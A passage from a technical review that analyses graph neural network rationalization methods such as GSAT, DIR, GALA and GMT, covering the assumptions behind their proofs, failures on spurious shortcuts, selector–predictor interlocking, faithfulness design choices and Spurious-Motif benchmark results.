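GSAT and DIR both come with a proof that their objective favours the subgraph that determines the label over parts that correlate with it, but the proofs rely on assumptions that real molecules often violate. Later work has shown that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable when the training data do not record which environment each graph came from.

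### GSAT's theorem

Miao and colleagues assume that every graph $G$ contains a subgraph $G_S^*$ that determines the label up to noise:

$$Y = f(G_S^*) + \varepsilon.$$

The function $f$ must be invertible, so that each value of $f$ comes from only one subgraph, and the noise $\varepsilon$ must be independent of $G$. Under these conditions, selecting $G_S^*$ maximizes the bottleneck objective $I(G_S;Y) - \beta I(G_S;G)$ for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The theorem holds even if the rest of the graph correlates with the label.

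The proof begins by rewriting the objective. A rationale taken from $G$ can't reveal anything about the label that $G$ doesn't, so the rules for mutual information give

$$I(G_S;Y) - \beta I(G_S;G) = (1-\beta)\,I(G;Y) - (1-\beta)\,I(G;Y \mid G_S) - \beta\, I(G;G_S \mid Y).$$

The term $(1-\beta)I(G;Y)$ is the same for every selection. The other two terms subtract nonnegative amounts, so any selection that makes both zero is optimal.

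- $I(G;Y \mid G_S)$ is what the rest of the graph still reveals about the label once we know the rationale. For $G_S^*$ it is zero, because only the noise remains unexplained and the noise is unrelated to the graph.
- $I(G;G_S \mid Y)$ is what the rationale reveals about the graph beyond the label. Miao and colleagues argue that this is also zero for $G_S^*$, because inverting $f$ recovers the subgraph from the label and the noise.

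The theorem gives the right answer on Spurious-Motif with $b = 0.9$. If we treat each type of motif and each type of base as one fixed graph, then at $\beta = 0.5$ the motif alone scores highest, at 0.79. The motif and base together score 0.51. The base alone scores 0.22, even though it predicts the label 90% of the time in training, and an empty rationale scores 0.

### Noise and multiple causes

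The argument about $I(G;G_S \mid Y)$ has a gap. A graph determines its true subgraph, so for $G_S^*$ this term equals $H(G_S^* \mid Y)$, the uncertainty about the true subgraph given the label. It is zero only if the label identifies the subgraph exactly, and noise prevents that. Even if the noise is independent of the graph, it depends on the graph once we know the label, because the graph and the label together determine whether the label is wrong.

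For example, suppose there are two equally likely true subgraphs, one for each label, and an assay records the wrong label 10% of the time. The true subgraph then carries 0.53 bits about the recorded label and 1 bit about the molecule. At $\beta = 0.6$ it scores $0.53 - 0.60 = -0.07$, while the empty graph scores 0. According to the theorem, the true subgraph should score highest for any $\beta$ up to 1, but here it scores higher than the empty graph only when $\beta$ is below 0.53.

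The theorem also fails when several groups can cause the same property, as with solubility, because $f$ is then not invertible. Suppose that a quarter of the molecules are soluble because of an OH group, a quarter because of an NH₂ group, and half are insoluble because of a chlorine atom. Selecting the responsible group every time determines the label and retains 1.5 bits of information about the molecule, for a score of $1 - 1.5\beta$. Selecting the chlorine in insoluble molecules and nothing in soluble ones also determines the label but retains only 1 bit, for a score of $1 - \beta$. The second selection therefore scores higher for every positive $\beta$, even though it leaves out both groups that make molecules soluble.

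Newer methods use the same assumption. A proof in *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) treats the true subgraph as constant for any given label, so again $H(G_S^* \mid Y) = 0$. Even Spurious-Motif meets this condition only if we ignore the node features, which are random numbers.

Requiring the noise to be independent of the graph rules out another common case. Suppose a compound tests active by mistake and chemists then make more compounds on its scaffold. The scaffold now helps predict the recorded label, including its errors, even when we know the true cause. This is the partially informative model from the CIGA paper, in which the shortcut follows from the label. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) say in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* that bottleneck methods can't handle such shifts.

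GSAT also trains a different objective from the exact one in the theorem. Its training objective does not penalize keeping every edge with probability $r = 0.7$. At that probability, about 20 of the roughly 29 base edges in an average Spurious-Motif training graph survive each draw, which is probably enough to tell a tree from a wheel. The exact objective would penalize this use of the base.

The theorem shows that the true subgraph is optimal, but not that it is the only optimal choice. It therefore does not rule out the selector described earlier, which encodes the label in whether it picks one ring carbon or two.

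### DIR's guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove two results about DIR, both for graphs in which the causal part $C$ alone determines the label and the remainder $S$ does not influence $C$.

The first result is that the true rule satisfies DIR's criterion. Replacing the remainder of every graph with the same $s$ changes neither the causal parts nor the labels. The true rule therefore has the same risk for every $s$, so the variance is zero, and no other rule has a lower average risk.

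The second result is that only the true rule satisfies the criterion, provided that the loss function is strict (any departure from the best prediction increases the loss) and that exactly one subgraph can serve as $C$. The proof is that any rule that disagrees with the true one on some graph must have a higher loss there.

This proof compares the predictions of both rules when they are given the true causal part. It shows that the predictor will be right if the selector is, but not that training will lead the selector to the causal part. The uniqueness condition can hold only if something limits the subgraph's size, because if a nitro group determines the label, so does the nitro group plus one ring carbon. In practice, DIR limits size only through the share of edges that the user sets.

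Both results also concern replacing the true remainder, but during training DIR can replace only what its selector has left out. Chen and colleagues show how this can fail.

### When swapping makes the shortcut stronger

Chen and colleagues use a family of artificial datasets called two-piece graphs. Each graph has one of two labels and consists of a causal piece and a shortcut piece, each of which usually matches the label. The causal piece matches equally often in every environment, while the shortcut piece's match rate varies.

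Suppose the causal piece is a nitro group, which matches the label 75% of the time, and the shortcut is a type of ring. The ring matches 90% of the time in one laboratory's data and 80% in another's, so it matches 85% of the time in the combined data. A selector trained on the combined data may well choose the ring, because it is the better predictor.

DIR and GREA would then treat the ring as the rationale and the nitro group as the complement. They attach the complement of a randomly chosen molecule to each ring but keep the label of the molecule that supplied the ring. In the new examples, the ring still matches the label 85% of the time, but the nitro group matches it 50% of the time, no better than chance. Further training therefore strengthens the model's reliance on the ring, which is the shortcut, because the swap has removed the label's correlation with the nitro group, the true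 cause.

### Why unlabeled environments are not enough

Some methods try to infer the environments instead of creating new ones. Chen and colleagues use another pair of laboratories to prove that this is impossible in general. The nitro group matches the label 80% of the time in both laboratories, while the ring matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Anyone who knows which laboratory each molecule came from can see that the nitro group is the stable predictor.

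In the combined data, however, both pieces match the label 80% of the time. If the ring were the cause instead, with a constant match rate of 80%, and the nitro group varied between 90% and 70%, the combined data would have exactly the same distribution. An algorithm that receives only the combined data must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them, even with more data or a larger network.

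Chen and colleagues conclude that learning the cause requires at least two assumptions.

- *Variation sufficiency* means that for every shortcut, the training data include two environments in which its relation to the label differs while the relation of the causal part stays the same. If a shortcut is equally reliable everywhere in the training data, even environment labels can't expose it.
- *Variation consistency* means that either the cause or the shortcut is the more strongly related to the label, and that this order is the same in every environment. The paper's formula, $H(C \mid Y) \neq H(S \mid Y)$, requires only that the two differ in strength. Each laboratory in the 80% example meets that requirement, so it is the consistent order that excludes the example.

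These assumptions are necessary but not sufficient. In the earlier example, the combined data show a match rate of 75% for the nitro group and 85% for the ring. The nitro group could be the cause, with a constant rate of 75%, while the ring's rate varies between 90% and 80%. But the ring could also be the cause, with a constant rate of 85%, while the nitro group's rate varies between 80% and 70%. Both possibilities satisfy the assumptions and give the same combined data, so an algorithm needs further information to choose between them.

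### The assumption GALA adds

Chen and colleagues' own method, GALA, gets this information from a second model, called the assistant. The assistant is an ordinary network trained on whole graphs, and GALA assumes that it relies on the shortcut. GALA separates the training graphs that the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. If the assistant predicts "house" whenever a graph contains a tree, it will be right about a house on a tree and wrong about a house on a wheel. GALA trains the selector to give these two graphs similar rationales, and the house is the part they share.

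CIGA draws its pairs at random, so when the shortcut is strong, few pairs have different bases. GALA searches for pairs that do.

The theorem for GALA assumes that the shortcuts in the two groups of graphs are unrelated given the label, and that the size of the causal subgraph is known. It depends heavily on the first assumption. If the assistant model relies on the true cause rather than the shortcut, the graphs it gets wrong are those in which the cause doesn't match the label, and the comparison between the groups can favour the shortcut.

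The graphs in the experiments had three classes. A piece with strength 0.7 followed the label in 70% of graphs and was random in the rest, so a perfect selector could reach about 80% accuracy. The table gives accuracy on test graphs from a shifted distribution.

| Method | Cause 0.8, shortcut 0.6 | Cause 0.8, shortcut 0.7 | Cause 0.8, shortcut 0.9 | Cause 0.7, shortcut 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
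| Ordinary training | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| Selector and predictor, prediction loss only | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
| GREA | 82.9 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| GSAT | 80.5 | 78.1 | 48.6 | 36.6 |
| GIL (infers environments) | 83.5 | 82.7 | 51.8 | 40.1 |
| CIGA | 84.0 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |

When the cause is stronger than the shortcut, most of the gain over ordinary training comes from splitting the model into a selector and a predictor. GREA and GSAT do slightly worse than this design trained on the prediction loss alone. When the shortcut is much stronger, GREA, GSAT and GIL all do worse than ordinary training, and only GALA does well.

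GALA also did well when the causal subgraph predicted the label better than the shortcut did, even though its assistant model should then learn the causal subgraph and mislead GALA. The ordinary prediction loss, which favours the stronger predictor, or hyperparameter tuning may have compensated for this.

Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025) reran the comparison in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*. In the hardest setting, GALA reached 64.4% rather than 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. This was still far above ordinary training (42.1%) and GSAT (36.5%).

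Halder and colleagues' own model, RIG, changes how training treats the complement. CIGAv2 rewards a complement that predicts the label. They object that when the shortcut follows from the cause, the true complement adds no information about the label beyond what the cause already provides. RIG therefore rewards only redundant information, which the rationale and the complement both carry. It reached 65.6% in the hardest setting, too close to GALA's result to establish an improvement. RIG uses the same kind of assistant, so it also depends on the assistant learning the shortcut.

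### Results on Spurious-Motif

Random guessing gives 33% accuracy on Spurious-Motif. The fairest comparison between GSAT and DIR on this dataset uses the type of network that Wu and colleagues chose for DIR. It also includes IRM and V-REx, two general methods for learning stable predictors from several environments. Wu and colleagues had no real environments for these two methods, so they used random groups instead.

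| Method | Accuracy, $b=0.5$ | Accuracy, $b=0.7$ | Accuracy, $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.7 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| V-REx | 39.4 | 39.1 | 34.8 |
| IRM | 41.3 | 40.2 | 35.1 |
| DIR | 45.5 | 43.4 | 39.9 |
| GSAT | 53.3 | 56.5 | 53.1 |
| GSAT started from a trained network | 43.3 | 42.5 | 45.8 |

DIR beat ordinary training by 6.3 points at $b = 0.9$. But it also won by 4.0 points, 47.0% to 43.0%, on balanced data with no shortcut, so perhaps only about two of the 6.3 points come from avoiding the shortcut.

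GSAT's lead is much larger, but it may not be reliable. When Cai and colleagues trained GSAT with the same type of network in 2026, they got 42.6%, 45.8% and 41.3%. With these results, GSAT's lead over DIR at $b = 0.9$ shrinks from 13 points to 1.4, and at $b = 0.5$ GSAT is behind DIR. Their network had different layer sizes, which may explain some of the difference between the two sets of GSAT results.

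GSAT did find more of the motif than DIR. At $b = 0.9$, 42% of GSAT's five highest-ranked edges belonged to the motif, compared with 19% of DIR's. Starting GSAT from a trained network raised its share to 52%, even though accuracy fell.

Miao and colleagues also tested GIN and PNA, again measuring agreement with the motif by ROC-AUC.

| Network and method | Accuracy, $b=0.5$ | $b=0.7$ | $b=0.9$ | Agreement, $b=0.5$ | $b=0.7$ | $b=0.9$ |
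|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, ordinary training | 39.9 | 39.0 | 38.6 | – | – | – |
| GIN, 2020 bottleneck | 54.4 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 57.3 | 62.9 | 47.3 |
| GIN, DIR | 45.5 | 41.1 | 37.6 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 49.1 |
| GIN, GSAT | 52.7 | 49.1 | 44.2 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| GIN, GSAT from a trained network | 46.6 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| PNA, ordinary training | 68.2 | 66.4 | 61.4 | – | – | – |
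| PNA, GSAT | 68.7 | 64.4 | 57.0 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| PNA, GSAT from a trained network | 69.7 | 67.3 | 61.5 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 89.5 |

On Spurious-Motif, the choice of network affects accuracy more than the choice of method. At $b = 0.9$, replacing GIN with PNA raises the accuracy of ordinary training by 23 points, while adding GSAT to GIN raises it by 6. With PNA, GSAT lowers accuracy from 61.4% to 57.0%. Much of the benchmark's difficulty therefore seems to come from recognizing a small motif in a large test graph, which a more expressive network can do without selecting a rationale. This makes the benchmark a weaker test of shortcut removal than its design suggests. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) warns more generally that conclusions from a few synthetic datasets often don't carry over to real graphs.

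Ordinary PNA training is also a strong baseline at $b = 0.9$. Cai and colleagues' repeated selection reached 55.7% with PNA, and their version with extra training reached 59.4%. Their table compares these figures with 61.4% for GSAT, but Miao and colleagues report that figure for PNA alone. The version with extra training is therefore more accurate than GSAT, which reached 57.0%, but less accurate than ordinary training. At $b = 0.7$, it outperforms both, with 69.8%.

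### Finding the motif without predicting better

Starting GSAT from a trained GIN at $b = 0.9$ raises agreement from 72.0 to 83.6 but lowers accuracy from 44.2% to 39.7%, about the same accuracy as ordinary training gives. Good agreement with the motif is therefore not evidence that a model has stopped using the shortcut. The 2020 bottleneck's relatively high accuracy was likewise not evidence that it had found the motif.

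One possible reason is that agreement depends only on the order of the scores. If every motif edge scores 0.95 and every base edge 0.7, agreement is perfect, but messages along the base still pass at 70% of their strength. A network first trained on whole graphs has probably learned to use the base, and GSAT's penalty does not discourage this.

The predictor may instead use the motif but often fail to recognize it, because the test graphs are much larger than the training graphs. Cai and colleagues' results with GIN give this some support. Their repeated selection pushes the weights of base edges further towards zero, and at $b = 0.9$ it raised agreement from 72.0 to 80.5, but accuracy stayed at 44%. If messages from the base were the main problem, weakening them should have raised accuracy, although the predictor had not trained on edges with such low weights, which may have cancelled out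 the benefit. A more direct test would be to replace the bases in the test graphs and count how often the predictions change.

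## How the selector and the predictor affect each other

A selector can rank the motif's edges at the top while the predictor still uses something else. The predictor trains only on what the selector picks, and the selector learns which picks are good only from the predictor's errors. This dependence is why they are trained together, but it also causes some of these models' failures.

### The case for joint training

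Post-hoc explainers freeze a trained predictor $f$ and search for a selector $e$ that maximizes $I(f(e(G));Y)$ under some limit on the selection. Miao and colleagues describe this search as a single projection from a model trained with no limit on information to the point within the limit that loses the least information about the label. Because $f$ is frozen, the search excludes other predictors that might do much better within the limit.

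Suppose a predictor gives a molecule two points for a nitro group and two for a carbon ring, and predicts "mutagenic" at three points or more. If every training molecule has a ring, this rule works as well as one based only on the nitro group. But the nitro group alone scores two points, so the predictor labels it "not mutagenic". The explainer therefore has to add the ring to keep the prediction "mutagenic". Joint training could instead lower the threshold to two.

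Miao and colleagues' experiments with ten random seeds fit this account. The frozen predictors were about 100% accurate on BA-2Motifs and 90% on Mutag, so poor training isn't why the explanations were unstable. GNNExplainer's training loss on BA-2Motifs also stayed high, as one would expect if the predictor could not classify fragments correctly.

However, joint training alone does not make explanations stable. DIR and the 2020 bottleneck also train the selector and predictor together, yet DIR's results on Mutag and the bottleneck's on BA-2Motifs varied even more between seeds than PGExplainer's. GSAT's small variation must therefore also depend on something else, probably its random edge dropping.

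### How the parts lock each other in

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) uses a text example to describe a basic problem with joint training. A selector has to pick one of two sentences, and the first is more informative about the label. The table gives example prediction losses for each combination.

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
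|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best combination has a loss of 1. But suppose the selector starts with sentence 2 and the predictor adapts to it, for a loss of 2. If the selector alone switches to sentence 1, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor has never trained on that sentence. If the predictor alone switches, the loss rises to 20. Neither can lower the loss by switching alone, so they stay at a loss of 2, which the paper calls interlocking.

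The mathematical cause is the shape of the loss. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the selector picks sentence 1. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in $\pi$. If the predictor always adapts fully, the selector faces the lowest of these lines at each point, and the minimum of several straight lines is a concave function, which bulges upwards. With only the two predictors in the table, it is

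$$L^*(\pi) = \min(20 - 19\pi,\; 2 + 8\pi).$$

The loss is 2 at $\pi = 0$, rises to 7.3 at $\pi = 2/3$ and falls to 1 at $\pi = 1$. If $\pi$ starts below $2/3$, gradient descent moves it to 0, and the selector ends up choosing the wrong sentence.

Soft attention gives the predictor both sentences with different weights. Under certain conditions its loss is convex, so it doesn't have this trap. But the loss is usually lowest when both sentences get some weight, because the predictor then has more information. The less informative sentence may even get the larger weight, so the weights are a poor guide to what matters.

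The paper's remedy, A2R, uses both soft and hard selection. The same attention weights feed a soft predictor and determine which sentence a second, hard predictor receives. The selector learns from the soft predictor's loss and from a penalty on disagreement between the two predictors. After training, A2R keeps only the hard predictor.

To produce interlocking on purpose, the researchers first trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance, and then trained the whole model to predict the aroma rating. Only 0.5% of the test reviews had the right rationale in the first sentence. F1 combines the share of selected words that annotators had marked and the share of marked words that the model selected.

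| Passes of pre-training | Standard: first sentence picked | Standard: F1 | Standard: accuracy | A2R: first sentence picked | A2R: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 61.5 | 82.6% | 10.4% | 69.2 |
| 15 | 31.2% | 49.3 | 80.4% | 35.7% | 51.7 |
| 20 | 80.5% | 11.0 | 76.8% | 41.5% | 46.3 |

The standard method's rationales became almost useless, but its accuracy fell by only six points, so someone who checked only accuracy could easily miss the problem. A2R helped, but not always, since for the palate rating, both methods picked the first sentence in at least 97% of reviews after 20 passes of pre-training.

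Shortcuts can have the same effect. In a second test, the researchers added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review so that the mark matched the label 80% of the time. The right sentences predict the label better than the mark does, but for aroma the standard method still picked the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews, compared with 29.8% for A2R. On the unmodified reviews, A2R raised F1 for palate from 51.0 to 58.0 and left F1 for appearance almost unchanged.

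### Evidence from graphs

According to *FR* (2022), the problem arises at the start of training, when the predictor overfits to the meaningless selections of an untrained selector. To fix this, *FR* shares one encoder between the selector and the predictor, as GSAT does.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show how well a predictor can fit a bad selection. They trained a selector to pick about 10% of the words in beer reviews, without rewarding accurate predictions. A predictor trained on the selected words still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same selected words, so they contained little relevant content. The first predictor did not generalize well to validation reviews, which suggests that it had memorized much of the training set. But with a training loss this low,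 further training would do little to change the selector.

They also compared the plain two-part design with FR and with their own addition, A2I, on BA-2Motifs and on GOODMotif, a three-class set of graphs with motifs. A2I trains a third network to find parts of the input that make the predictor give a wrong label, and trains the predictor to assign equal probability to every class for those parts.

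| Method | BA-2Motifs accuracy | BA-2Motifs F1 | GOODMotif accuracy | GOODMotif F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain selector and predictor | 95.2 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 43.2 |
| Plain with A2I | 95.2 | 40.0 | 63.7 | 44.6 |
| FR | 96.4 | 39.6 | 64.5 | 44.3 |
| FR with A2I | 96.5 | 42.3 | 66.5 | 46.1 |

On BA-2Motifs, the plain model is 95% accurate, although just over a third of what it selects lies in the motif, compared with about 20% for a random selection of the same size. The remedies raise F1 a little, but most of the gains are no larger than the standard deviations, which are 2.5 to 5 points.

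These results show that high accuracy constrains the selector very little, but they don't show that early selections locked it in. The selector and predictor can also learn a shared code for the label, as *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) found for text. DIR's training fits the interlocking account better, since its rationales barely changed after the first phase. But in the GALA experiments, a plain two-part model did well when the cause predicted the label better than the shortcut did, so it did not get stuck on the shortcut. Pre-training a graph predictor on the wrong part of the graph, as in the beer experiment, would test for interlocking directly.

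*Cooperative Classification and Rationalization for Graph Generalization* (2024) applies a remedy similar to A2R to graphs. It trains a classifier on whole graphs alongside the two-part model and pulls the rationale's vector towards the classifier's vector for the whole graph, which narrows the search for the right rationale. The vector for the whole graph may also describe the complement. To reduce this risk, the method infers environments from the complements and uses them when training the classifier.

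GSAT may avoid some interlocking because even edges that seem unneeded survive most draws, so the predictor keeps training on them and the selector can still learn whether they are useful. This also means that the predictor receives much more than the rationale.

### Average graphs and average predictions

GSAT uses its edge probabilities as weights after training, which gives the predictor the average of all the subgraphs that the selector might have drawn. Chen and colleagues, who developed GMT, point out that the prediction from an average subgraph generally differs from the average of the predictions:

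$$f(\mathbb{E}[G_S]) \ne \mathbb{E}[f(G_S)].$$

The two sides are equal if $f$ is linear in the edge weights. Message passing with more than one round is not linear in them, even in a network without nonlinear functions, because each round multiplies by the weights again.

Suppose an undirected edge between atoms A and B is kept with probability 0.7. In two rounds of message passing, information can travel from A to B and back. If the model draws subgraphs, the edge is either present for both steps or absent for both, so this walk has weight 1 in 70% of draws and 0 in the rest, which gives an expected weight of 0.7. The soft mask multiplies the message by 0.7 at each step, so the walk has weight $0.7^2 = 0.49$. For a four-step walk along the same edge, the expected weight with drawn subgraphs is still 0.7, but the soft mask gives $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$.

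In a linear network, the gap appears only when a walk uses the same edge more than once. A walk along two different edges has an expected weight of $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ under both methods, because the model draws the edges independently. Chen and colleagues' proof for linear networks compares powers of a single edge weight, so it covers walks that repeat an edge. Nonlinear layers create further differences. For example, a predictor might output "house" for most of the possible subgraphs but "cycle" for their average.

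GSAT's noisy soft mask doesn't remove the gap during training, because each repeated message-passing step still shrinks the message, whereas a true coin flip would either keep it whole or drop it.

### GMT

GMT-lin, one of GMT's two versions, applies the edge weights in only one round of message passing, in practice the first, and leaves the edges unweighted in the others. In the example above, the step out has weight 0.7 and the step back has weight 1, so the product is the correct 0.7. But every edge then passes messages at full strength in the later rounds, even one with a probability of zero. GMT-lin therefore closes the gap by letting the predictor use more of the complement.

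GMT-sam draws several subgraphs with hard masks and averages the predictions for them. Chen and colleagues prove that for $t$ draws and $C$ classes, the result is within $\varepsilon C/2$ of the exact average with probability at least $1 - e^{-t\varepsilon^2/4}$. This bound is loose, since 100 draws and two classes guarantee only a 63% probability that the error is at most 0.2. More draws can also make training worse. Early on, when the edge probabilities are not yet informative, the selector may set every edge's probability to $r$, which makes GSAT's penalty zero. When this happens, Chen and colleagues start with a higher $r$, a stronger penalty and a single draw.

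After GMT-sam is trained, its selector is frozen and a new predictor is trained. This final predictor normally receives a soft mask again, to avoid repeated sampling, so the guarantee for GMT-sam does not apply to it. Variants, such as setting the lowest scores to zero, were also tried and compared by validation performance to choose among them.

The new predictor accounts for most of the gain in accuracy on Spurious-Motif:

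| Selector | Predictor | $b=0.5$ | $b=0.7$ | $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT with GIN | Trained jointly | 47.5 | 43.6 | 45.4 |
| GSAT with GIN | New | 46.5 | 45.1 | 47.8 |
| GMT-sam with GIN | Trained jointly | 46.9 | 48.8 | 46.8 |
| GMT-sam with GIN | New | 60.1 | 54.3 | 55.8 |
| GMT-sam with PNA | Trained jointly | 60.0 | 61.7 | 53.0 |
| GMT-sam with PNA | New | 72.0 | 69.7 | 67.9 |

With PNA at $b = 0.9$, the jointly trained predictor does worse than ordinary training, which reaches 61.4%, while the new predictor does better. This is some of the best evidence on graphs that a predictor can keep relying on what it learned from earlier selections. The test isn't clean, because the new predictor also has its own encoder and receives a different kind of mask. Retraining barely helps GSAT, so the choice of selector matters too. With GIN, GMT-sam's agreement with the motif was 85.5 at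 $b = 0.5$ and 73.5 at $b = 0.9$, compared with 74.5 and 65.3 for GSAT. The differences on Molhiv were small. With PNA, GMT-sam's ROC-AUC was 80.6% and GSAT's was 79.8%, a gap of about one standard deviation.

Chen and colleagues also propose a measure called counterfactual fidelity. Its formal definition requires a model's predictions for two graphs to differ by at least some fixed share of $\delta$ whenever the graphs' true label probabilities differ by at least $\delta$. They prove that a model meets this requirement if its predictions are close enough to the true probabilities. But an accurate ordinary network would meet it too, so the formal definition doesn't test the rationale.

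The version they compute is more informative. They replace the selector's scores with random ones that have the same mean and spread before the final sigmoid, run the predictor again and measure how far the prediction moves. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT's predictions moved a third to a half as far as those of GMT-sam with 10 or 100 draws. GSAT's predictor therefore depends less on which edges the selector scores highly, as expected if the predictor can use edges with low scores.

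However, a large movement is not always a good sign. The random scores change the rationale and the complement at the same time, so the measure can't distinguish the rationale's necessity from its lack of sufficiency. It also doesn't capture the selector's dependence on the complement.

### Four design choices

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) lists four design choices that help keep the complement out of the prediction. If the nitro group is the rationale in 4-chloronitrobenzene, each choice removes a way for the chlorine to affect the predictor.

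- *Hard scores* (HS) give every edge outside the rationale a weight of exactly zero, so no message from the chlorine reaches the ring.
- *Explanation readout* (ER) pools only the atoms in the rationale. Otherwise the chlorine enters the pooled vector directly, as it does in GSAT. With soft scores, ER scales each atom's vector by the average score of its edges.
- *Content features* (CF) means that the predictor starts from the atoms' original features, not from the selector's vectors, which already mix in information from other atoms.
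- *Local aggregations* (LA) means that atoms exchange messages only with their neighbours. Some networks add a virtual node connected to every atom, which carries information across the whole molecule.

None of the five models they examined has all four in its standard form. The other models in the table are GISST and RAGE, which are also self-explaining, and LECI, which uses adversarial training to find rationales that are stable across environments.

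| Model | HS | ER | CF | LA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GISST | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| RAGE | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| GSAT | No | No | Yes | Varies |
| LECI | No | No | Yes | Varies |
| CIGA | Keeps top edges | Yes | Varies | Varies |

"Varies" means the designers choose by cross-validation. The 2020 bottleneck and GREA would fail on CF because both build the rationale from vectors computed on the whole molecule.

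Azzolin and colleagues added the missing features and measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, using the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which stays low if either is low. (Different ways of measuring the two can give different rankings.) These are the results on BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, with accuracy first and faithfulness second:

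| Model | Original | With ER | With HS | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 79 / 27 | 80 / 33 | 71 / 31 | 73 / 33 |
| GISST | 84 / 23 | 85 / 27 | 83 / 19 | 81 / 15 |
| RAGE | 82 / 33 | 84 / 33 | 84 / 46 | 82 / 43 |

The only clear improvement is RAGE with hard scores. GSAT gains six points with ER, which is less than the original model's standard deviation of eight.

Hard scores can also harm training. On Motif2, a synthetic set with known motifs, they cut GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53% and its faithfulness from 61 to 24. Azzolin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training with scores of exactly zero. Interlocking may contribute, since a predictor that never receives an edge can't learn to use it. But in their tests on shifted Motif2 data, hard scores raised GSAT's accuracy from 75% to 86% while lowering its faithfulness from 58 to 42, so the effect depends on the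 training setup.

ER was more reliable. It improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 comparisons and left it unchanged in four. The largest gain in accuracy was for LECI on graphs made from images of coloured digits, where ER raised it from 26% to 58%. Adding HS and LA to ER brought it to 75%.

The 15 comparisons leave out the two hardest datasets, including LBAPcore, whose molecules are labelled by how strongly they bind to a target. On LBAPcore, ER raised LECI's faithfulness from 43 to 46 but lowered GSAT's from 40 to 32 and CIGA's from 33 to 9. With ER, HS and LA together, LECI's accuracy fell from 71% to 59%. The models often gave nearly equal scores to all parts of a molecule, and an ordinary GIN reached 69.7% accuracy, about the same as the original models. Azzolin and colleagues suspect that selecting a small subgraph offers no advantage on this dataset. If so, forcing the predictor to use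 only a small part of the molecule will remove useful information.

A model with all four features can still be unfaithful, because the selector's choice can depend on the chlorine. Azzolin and colleagues therefore also recommend making the selector more stable when irrelevant parts of the graph change.

### Why finding the invariant subgraph is not enough

The invariant subgraph is the part of a graph whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a model can select exactly this subgraph and still not be invariant. If the subgraph is not strictly sufficient, then by definition some change to the rest of the graph alters the model's prediction. The rest of the graph differs between environments, so the prediction can differ too.

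Strict sufficiency is demanding because it requires the prediction to stay the same under every possible change to the complement. A model would fail this condition even if its predictions changed only with complements that occur in no environment, though its predictions would still be stable in practice.

The argument could explain why GSAT sometimes finds the motif in Spurious-Motif without predicting better. Azzolin and colleagues ran a relevant test on Motif2, replacing each complement with one from another graph and removing random edges from it. On a scale where 100 means that predictions stay the same, GSAT scored 78 on familiar data and 76 on shifted data, so the complement seems to affect its predictions. However, its rationales overlapped only weakly with the motifs, at about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some swaps probably replaced part of the motif too.

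They also derive a bound on how much the average probability $p(y \mid G)$ that the model gives to the correct label can change between familiar and shifted data:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}[p(y\mid G)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shifted}}[p(y\mid G)]\big| \le \mathbb{E}\big[k_1\lambda_{\text{edges}} + k_2\lambda_{\text{features}} + \lambda_{\text{suff}}\big].$$

The first two $\lambda$ terms measure how far the rationale's edges and features are from those of the invariant subgraph. The third measures how much the prediction changes when the complement does. Each term adds up its values for the familiar and the shifted data. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ limit how quickly the model's output can change. If all the terms are small, the model performs about equally well on both kinds of data, though it could perform badly on both. If they are large, the bound doesn't rule out a large difference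 in performance.

To test the link, Azzolin and colleagues compared LECI, CIGA and GSAT on three sets of synthetic motif graphs. They added each model's faithfulness to a score for how well it found the invariant subgraph. When this sum was higher, the probability of the correct label and the accuracy tended to change less, with correlations of −0.83 and −0.74. Both correlations are strong, but they come from only a few combinations of models and datasets, and none of the datasets is molecular. Because the two scores were combined, it's also unclear from these correlations whether faithfulness helps beyond finding the right subgraph.

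## Rationales that encode the label

The selector receives the whole molecule, so it can compute the label itself and encode it in its choice of atoms. Any choice that differs between the classes will do. The selector described earlier picks one ring carbon for mutagens and two for all other molecules, so the predictor can be right every time by counting carbons. Such a selection is a *label-encoding rationale*, which papers also call a degenerate explanation.

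Better optimization won't necessarily remove a rationale that encodes the label, because such a rationale can have the lowest possible loss. This differs from interlocking, in which the selector and the predictor get stuck at a higher loss than they could reach together.

### Red, blue, green and violet

Azzolin and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with 5,000 synthetic graphs. Each graph has up to 100 red and blue nodes with random edges between them, plus one green node and one violet node without edges. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and 0 otherwise. The green and violet nodes appear in every graph, so they carry no information about the label.

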